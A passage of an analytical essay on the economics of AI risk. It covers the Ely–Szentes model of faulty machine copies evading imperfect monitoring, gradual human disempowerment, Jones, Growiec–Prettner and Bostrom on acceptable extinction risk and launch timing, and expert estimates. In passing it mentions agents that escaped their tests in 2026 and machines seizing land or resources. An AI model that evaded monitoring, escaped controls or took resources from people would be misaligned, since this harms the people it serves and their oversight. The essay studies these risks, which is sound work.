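The market can prevent this if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. Machines that make too many copies then sell for nothing, a firm loses money by powering one, and the faulty line dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that the right prices can keep the efficient economy stable in this case. If buyers know nothing about the software, the only stable outcome is that people consume nothing. Their main theorem is that the same is true even when buyers have good information, unless it is perfect.

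The proof turns on errors small enough to escape notice. Buyers see a measurement of how many copies a machine made, which can be wrong by at most *a* in either direction. A normal machine makes one copy, so buyers accept any reading up to 1 + *a*. Let G(x) be the chance that the measurement error is no greater than x. A machine that makes *h* copies, with *h* slightly above 1, then multiplies in each generation by at least

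h × G(1 + a − h)

Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and that the probability of a measurement error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at the limit. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives a suspicious reading about one time in eight. If buyers then destroy its copies, its line shrinks. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a suspicious reading only once in 200 times, so its line grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, even though buyers destroy every copy that looks suspicious.

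### Does the result survive outside the model?

The theorem applies only if measurement errors near the limit are very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would give a suspicious reading 5 per cent of the time, and its line would shrink by about 4 per cent per generation. With errors of this kind, accurate but imperfect monitoring could keep the efficient economy stable.

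Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't show how fast the economy would change. At 0.5 per cent per generation, a line that began as one machine in a million would take about 2,800 generations to become as common as the original. No other variant would grow noticeably faster under the same monitoring. Measurements ten times as accurate would make the spread about a hundred times slower. The theorem also shows that the efficient economy is unstable, but not that it would end up with no consumption.

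Buyers in the model treat all readings within the normal range alike, which makes sense while faulty machines are too rare to affect prices. Once faulty machines became common, buyers would have reason to pay less for a machine with a reading near the top of the range.

Exact copying is a stronger assumption. A factory today doesn't install its own control software on the products it makes, and owners who loaded an audited program onto every new machine would remove inherited errors. The assumption is more plausible for AI systems that train their successors, because a model can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless.

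Ely and Szentes regard human control of the electricity as a best case for people, but people in their model cannot act together. In the final state, people own all the power and receive nothing for it, so they would lose nothing by switching everything off and starting again with efficient machines. A government could do this every few hundred generations and keep slow-growing variants rare. The model is therefore good evidence that prices alone may fail to protect people, but it leaves open whether governments would fail too.

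### Disempowerment without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could fail for a similar reason. They say economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people to function. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and most consumers have money because someone needs their work. Governments also depend on their citizens, but those funded by oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to them, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies might be even less responsive.

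The argument also extends to culture. A belief that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such a belief alive without human believers. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed an erratic personality called Sydney. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and researchers found that models from other companies could easily reproduce the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but the ease with which machines reproduced it helped it spread.

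This process can happen even if every AI obeys. A company replaces its staff because its rivals have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Tests for deception or rule-breaking would not detect a problem. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on that support even though the state no longer needs them.

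The step from lost influence to death is the least certain. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, or that markets could stop supplying things only people need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from displaced labour to people who can't afford to survive, but it follows an existing scenario and adds no independent evidence. As in the earlier example of a tenfold rise in output, a small transfer would prevent such deaths. People would starve only if whoever controlled the economy refused even that, so the argument depends much more on political power than on wages.

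Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the paper in *Why do we need social singularity?* for leaving out resistance and including only feedback loops that make matters worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, often before the feared event arrives. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and he argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before the technology exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

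Jedlička's criticism is partly fair. The training pauses and calls for slower development in 2026 are examples of the resistance he describes, though they came while people still did most of the world's work. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that competitors would displace anyone who held back, and that automated police could stop protests before they had any effect. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while strikes and refusals still cause disruption. Jedlička doesn't claim that things would end well, only that a smooth decline isn't the only possible future.

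People could also die out by having too few children. A reader of AI Impacts remarked that half of humanity already has too few to replace itself, and that machines could make life so engaging that people stopped having any. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the last, 8 billion people would become 8,000 after about 34 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But groups that kept having larger families would make up a growing share of the population, so low birth rates would probably not cause extinction unless machines also kept those families small.

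### Between paradise and extinction

Loss of control could end in several ways that leave people alive.

| Outcome | Condition of people | Could they regain control? |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependence | Alive and possibly rich, but with little influence | Only if the machines allowed it |
| Directed labour | As many survive as the machines need | Perhaps, while the machines still need them |
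| Poverty beside machine wealth | Many can't meet basic needs | Unlikely |
| Joint collapse | Most die, and machines that depended on them fail too | Yes, if survivors can rebuild |

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe a comfortable dependence in which output grows and people may live better than they do now, but most economic activity no longer serves human purposes. They compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more and richer art than ever but have little influence over the states around them. They consider relative disempowerment a great loss because humanity could no longer choose its future. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

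Such an arrangement could also break down later. The Existential Risk Observatory's point about time applies here, since machines that stayed in control could change how they treated people at any stage. If the chance of this were 1 per cent per century, people would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries.

Trade might give machines a lasting reason to keep people alive. Suppose a machine can make 100 gears or do 20 inspections in an hour, while a person can make one gear or do one inspection. The machine gives up five gears for each inspection it does, but the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person does inspections in exchange for between one and five gears each. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it holds even though the machine is better at both jobs.

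People could gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on. If the land that feeds one person could instead power machines that make 50 gears an hour, someone who earns five gears an hour couldn't afford to rent it. People who owned the land could keep it only while machines respected their ownership, and trade wouldn't protect them if taking the land were easier than trading for it. Cotra also describes a later stage, well beyond self-sufficiency, at which people would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. If supervising a person cost more than the person's work was worth, people would have no labour to trade.

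Machines might instead leave people alive because doing so would take few resources. If people needed a thousandth of the available resources, a system that gave even slight weight to their survival might leave them that much. But the system would have to give their survival some weight, and it would have to give up more if keeping the climate habitable meant restricting industry across the whole planet. Machines that had never run the world alone might also keep some people in case something failed that only people knew how to repair, but they would need far fewer than 8 billion for that.

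## How much extinction risk would abundance be worth?

Economists weigh money against the risk of death when they assess road safety or vaccines, and several have applied the same method to AI. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and weight that number by the outcome's probability.

Suppose life today has a utility of 5 and death has a utility of 0. Powerful AI would either kill everyone, with probability r, or multiply everyone's consumption by c. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − r) × u(c) is greater than 5, where u(c) is the utility of the richer life. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 5/u(c).

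The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If utility is 5 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69. If utility is 6 − 1/c, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so utility never reaches 6. Both formulas give 5 today and put the same value on a small rise in income from today's level.

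| Consumption, compared with today | Largest acceptable risk, 5 + ln c | Largest acceptable risk, 6 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.2 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| 10 times | 31.5 per cent | 15.3 per cent |
| 100 times | 47.9 per cent | 16.5 per cent |
| A million times | 73.4 per cent | 16.7 per cent |

With the second formula, no amount of wealth justifies a risk above 16.7 per cent. Longer lives can justify a higher risk, because health gains don't lose value the way extra wealth does. If AI doubled the years people had left and consumption stayed the same, someone who valued every year equally would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. If consumption also rose tenfold, the limit would be 58 per cent, even with the second formula.

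### Jones's two models

Charles Jones, the economist who expects weak links to slow growth, built two models of this trade-off. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) takes the value of present life from American safety regulators, who value a life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. In the example above, the multiple is five.

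The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption halves the value of another dollar. If γ is 2, as in the utility function 6 − 1/c, each doubling cuts that value to a quarter. Jones notes that economists mostly work with values of 1 or more.

In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People choose how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

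δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, they should stop when v, which starts at 6, reaches 10.

| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
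|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2 per cent |

If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should never start, whatever their value of γ. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the model is more useful for showing what the decision is sensitive to than for making the decision.

His second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once. Mortality either stays the same or halves, and halving it would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

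| γ | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 per cent growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 per cent | 93.4 per cent | 57.2 per cent | 95.1 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29.0 per cent | 30.4 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent | 26.9 per cent |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent, less than half the 16.7 per cent limit in the earlier example. Most of the difference arises because people who refuse the gamble still get richer through ordinary growth, so abundance would add less. Without that growth, the limit in Jones's model would be 14.3 per cent.

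Longer lives account for most of the risk that people with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 per cent a year in addition to mortality, so halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent. That makes the future a third more valuable, which justifies a risk of 25 per cent even if nobody gets any richer.

But the comparison assumes that medicine makes no progress without the AI. If ordinary research achieved half the reduction in mortality, bringing it to 0.75 per cent, longer lives alone would justify a risk of only 14 per cent.

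Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent without health gains but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent with them. The 91.2 per cent figure assumes a fixed birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In another of his examples, where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the maximum acceptable risk is 50 per cent. Both figures depend on counting the welfare of extra people as a benefit, which many philosophers dispute.

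### A limit of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a far stricter limit with similar equations. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. With γ at 2, they find the gamble worthwhile only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45 per cent.

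The strict figure comes mainly from the value they put on present life. They set the utility of death equal to that of life at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion at $40,000 a year. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Using that value in their calculation and changing nothing else would put the limit at about 8 per cent.

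So the one-in-100,000 figure is weak evidence that people should refuse even tiny risks. Their logarithmic result is more informative because it implies that a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, which is much closer to Jones's figure.

Growiec and Prettner also consider machines that first bring growth and later cause certain extinction. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, people should accept these machines if extinction is at least 42 years away. This result depends heavily on the 3 per cent discount rate, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth as much as a year today.

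### How much should people pay to lower the risk?

People could spend money to reduce the danger, which a yes-or-no gamble treats as fixed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the COVID pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP by reducing economic activity to limit deaths. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

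How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's baseline case:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and in about two-thirds of the simulations it was at least 1 per cent. In a third, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures gives any weight to future generations.

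Jones's baseline figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP looks too high, even by his own numbers. He values eliminating the half a percentage point of risk that spending can remove at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The formula appears to measure spending in ten-year periods and benefits in single years, which overstates the benefits about tenfold.

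With matching units, the baseline case would justify no spending. If the risk were 10 per cent instead of 1, it would justify roughly the 15.8 per cent that Jones reports. These numbers come from his March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

The correction doesn't show that present spending is enough. Nobody has measured how much each dollar reduces the risk, and the first well-chosen projects may reduce it far more cheaply than Jones assumes. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has probably grown since then, but 1 per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year.

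Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption people in a safe, fast-growing economy would give up to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility, they would give up 87.5 per cent every year, for ever. Consumption in that economy grows by 30 per cent a year, so people who gave up that much would be back at today's level in about seven years.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if governments place no value on distant generations. They warn that a prominent argument based on future generations goes too far, because it would require people alive now to make extreme sacrifices that democratic governments could not impose.

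### Now, later or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since some 170,000 people die every day. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use.

His simplest calculation counts years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching such an AI at once would then raise life expectancy as long as

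(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any r below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure relies on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the limit drops to about 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure also relies on people caring only about the expected number of years. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But if people value later years only slightly less than earlier ones, to the degree he takes from health economics, the limit is still about 93 per cent.

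His other models let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk is low at the start, he finds it best to launch as soon as possible. If it is higher, the best delay is usually a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it pointless.

About 0.8 per cent of the world's population now dies each year. If the risk of extinction is 15 per cent and a year of research would remove a tenth of it, waiting a year lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which saves more of the people now alive than are lost through the delay. If the risk is only 5 per cent, the same research lowers it by half a point, and the delay loses more lives than it saves.

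Bostrom's models make waiting look worse than this. He turns a remaining life of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, about three times the actual rate. At 2.5 per cent, waiting would be a mistake in both of these cases. For an AI that starts with a 50 per cent risk, which research reduces by about a fifth each year, the best delay without discounting is nearly 8 years at Bostrom's death rate but more than 13 at the actual one. Death rates rise as people age, so the best delay lies between the two, but the models probably overstate the case for an early launch.

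Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after the first superintelligent system is ready but before anyone deploys it, because researchers could then study the real system. He therefore often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If tests during the pause can reveal danger, people should commit in advance to launching only if the results are good enough, rather than to a launch date.

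This plan works only if the finished system stays under control while researchers study it, and if the company keeps waiting to deploy it while competitors catch up. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The agents that escaped their tests in 2026 are a reason to doubt that a system is safe just because it hasn't been deployed.

Technical errors can also cause economists' models to miss the benefits of waiting. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that his code had settled on a nearby solution instead of searching for the best one. In the corrected version, a pause is optimal in some cases.

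### What the models leave out

The largest omission from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. When he posted the paper on a forum, he wrote that he had set aside the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake, and that an overall judgement would have to include that aim.

Counting future people greatly increases the value of delay. Suppose that, unless humanity dies out, future people will number 100 times today's population, and that their lives count equally. Waiting a year still means losing 0.8 per cent of today's population, but extinction would mean losing 101 times that population. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by as little as one part in 13,000.

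In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people want more than a long life for themselves, and also care about their children and about the world not ending. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a whole but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible one.

Jones also concedes that his models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten, since each individual faces the same odds. But if one person in ten died, more than 7 billion people would be left to mourn them, raise children and rebuild. Someone who thinks extinction is worse for that reason should accept less risk than Jones's tables allow.

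The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species. In the earlier example, someone with the first utility formula would accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a tenfold rise in consumption, and someone with the second would refuse, but both would face the same risk.

Requiring everyone's agreement would not be neutral either, because it would give the most cautious person a veto over treatments that dying people want. Still, people outside AI companies need some way to influence a decision this large. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few company leaders may make the choice alone, and that these leaders' careers suggest they are more willing than most people to take risks. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors can be expected to accept more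 risk than would be best for humanity.

Another problem is that the models give everyone the same gain, although the risk people have reason to accept depends on how their country divides the gains. In the earlier example of an economy that becomes ten times as rich, people who live on wages alone end up poorer, so they should accept no risk for the sake of income. If the income from land and resources went to workers, they would have 1.7 times as much as before, and under the formula 6 − 1/c they should accept a risk of up to about 7 per cent.

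If the gains do reach everyone, poor people have more reason than rich people to accept a risk of extinction. In Jones's first model, with γ set to 2, an American with average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept 4 per cent, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8 per cent.

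Bostrom also notes that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people. If waiting a year lowers the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points, the wait is clearly worthwhile for a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in that year is below 0.1 per cent, but not for a patient whose chance is 5 per cent.

Some critics object to the conclusion more than to the model. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström interprets Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's calculations give reasons to wait when the risk is high and research is reducing it, so the dispute is partly about how dangerous AI is now.

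### How likely is extinction?

In the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues. According to Jones, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10 per cent. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the averages.

The researchers answered in late 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests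 that many answers were rough impressions that the wording could easily change.

Forecasters have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together.

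| Who gave the estimate | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.4 per cent |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3 per cent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5 or 10 per cent |
| Carlsmith, revised estimate | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | More than 10 per cent |
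| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | No date | Close to certain |

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds the machine, while the forecasters also had to allow for the chance that nobody does by 2100. An estimate that includes disempowerment should also be higher than one for extinction alone. The survey and the tournament took place well before the incidents and faster progress of 2026, so they may not reflect what their participants think now.

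The rest comes from small differences that multiply. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, extinction happens if transformative AI arrives, it takes over, and its aims either are wrong from the start or go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Someone who gives each of these four events a 20 per cent chance gets a total risk of 1.4 per cent. The total is 19 per cent at 50 per cent each, and 61 per cent at 80 per cent each.

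No record of similar events can show who is right. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which is weak evidence of their accuracy on a unique event decades away. AI researchers know the technology better but have no forecasting record on such questions. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to enter the field or answer a survey about it.

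Most of the limits in the models fall within the range of these estimates. With 10 per cent growth, no health gains and γ at 2, Jones's limit is 4.9 per cent, so the gamble would be justified on the superforecasters' estimate but not on Carlsmith's. If AI also halved mortality, the limit would be 29 per cent, and only Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate in the table would clearly exceed it.

The comparison is rough because the survey and Carlsmith's estimate include futures in which people survive without power, while the models cover only death. If the bad outcome were always a comfortable but powerless life with a utility of 3 instead of 0, the acceptable risk would rise from 15.3 to 31 per cent under the formula 6 − 1/c with ten times the consumption. Someone who thought permanent powerlessness was as bad as death would still accept only 15.3 per cent.
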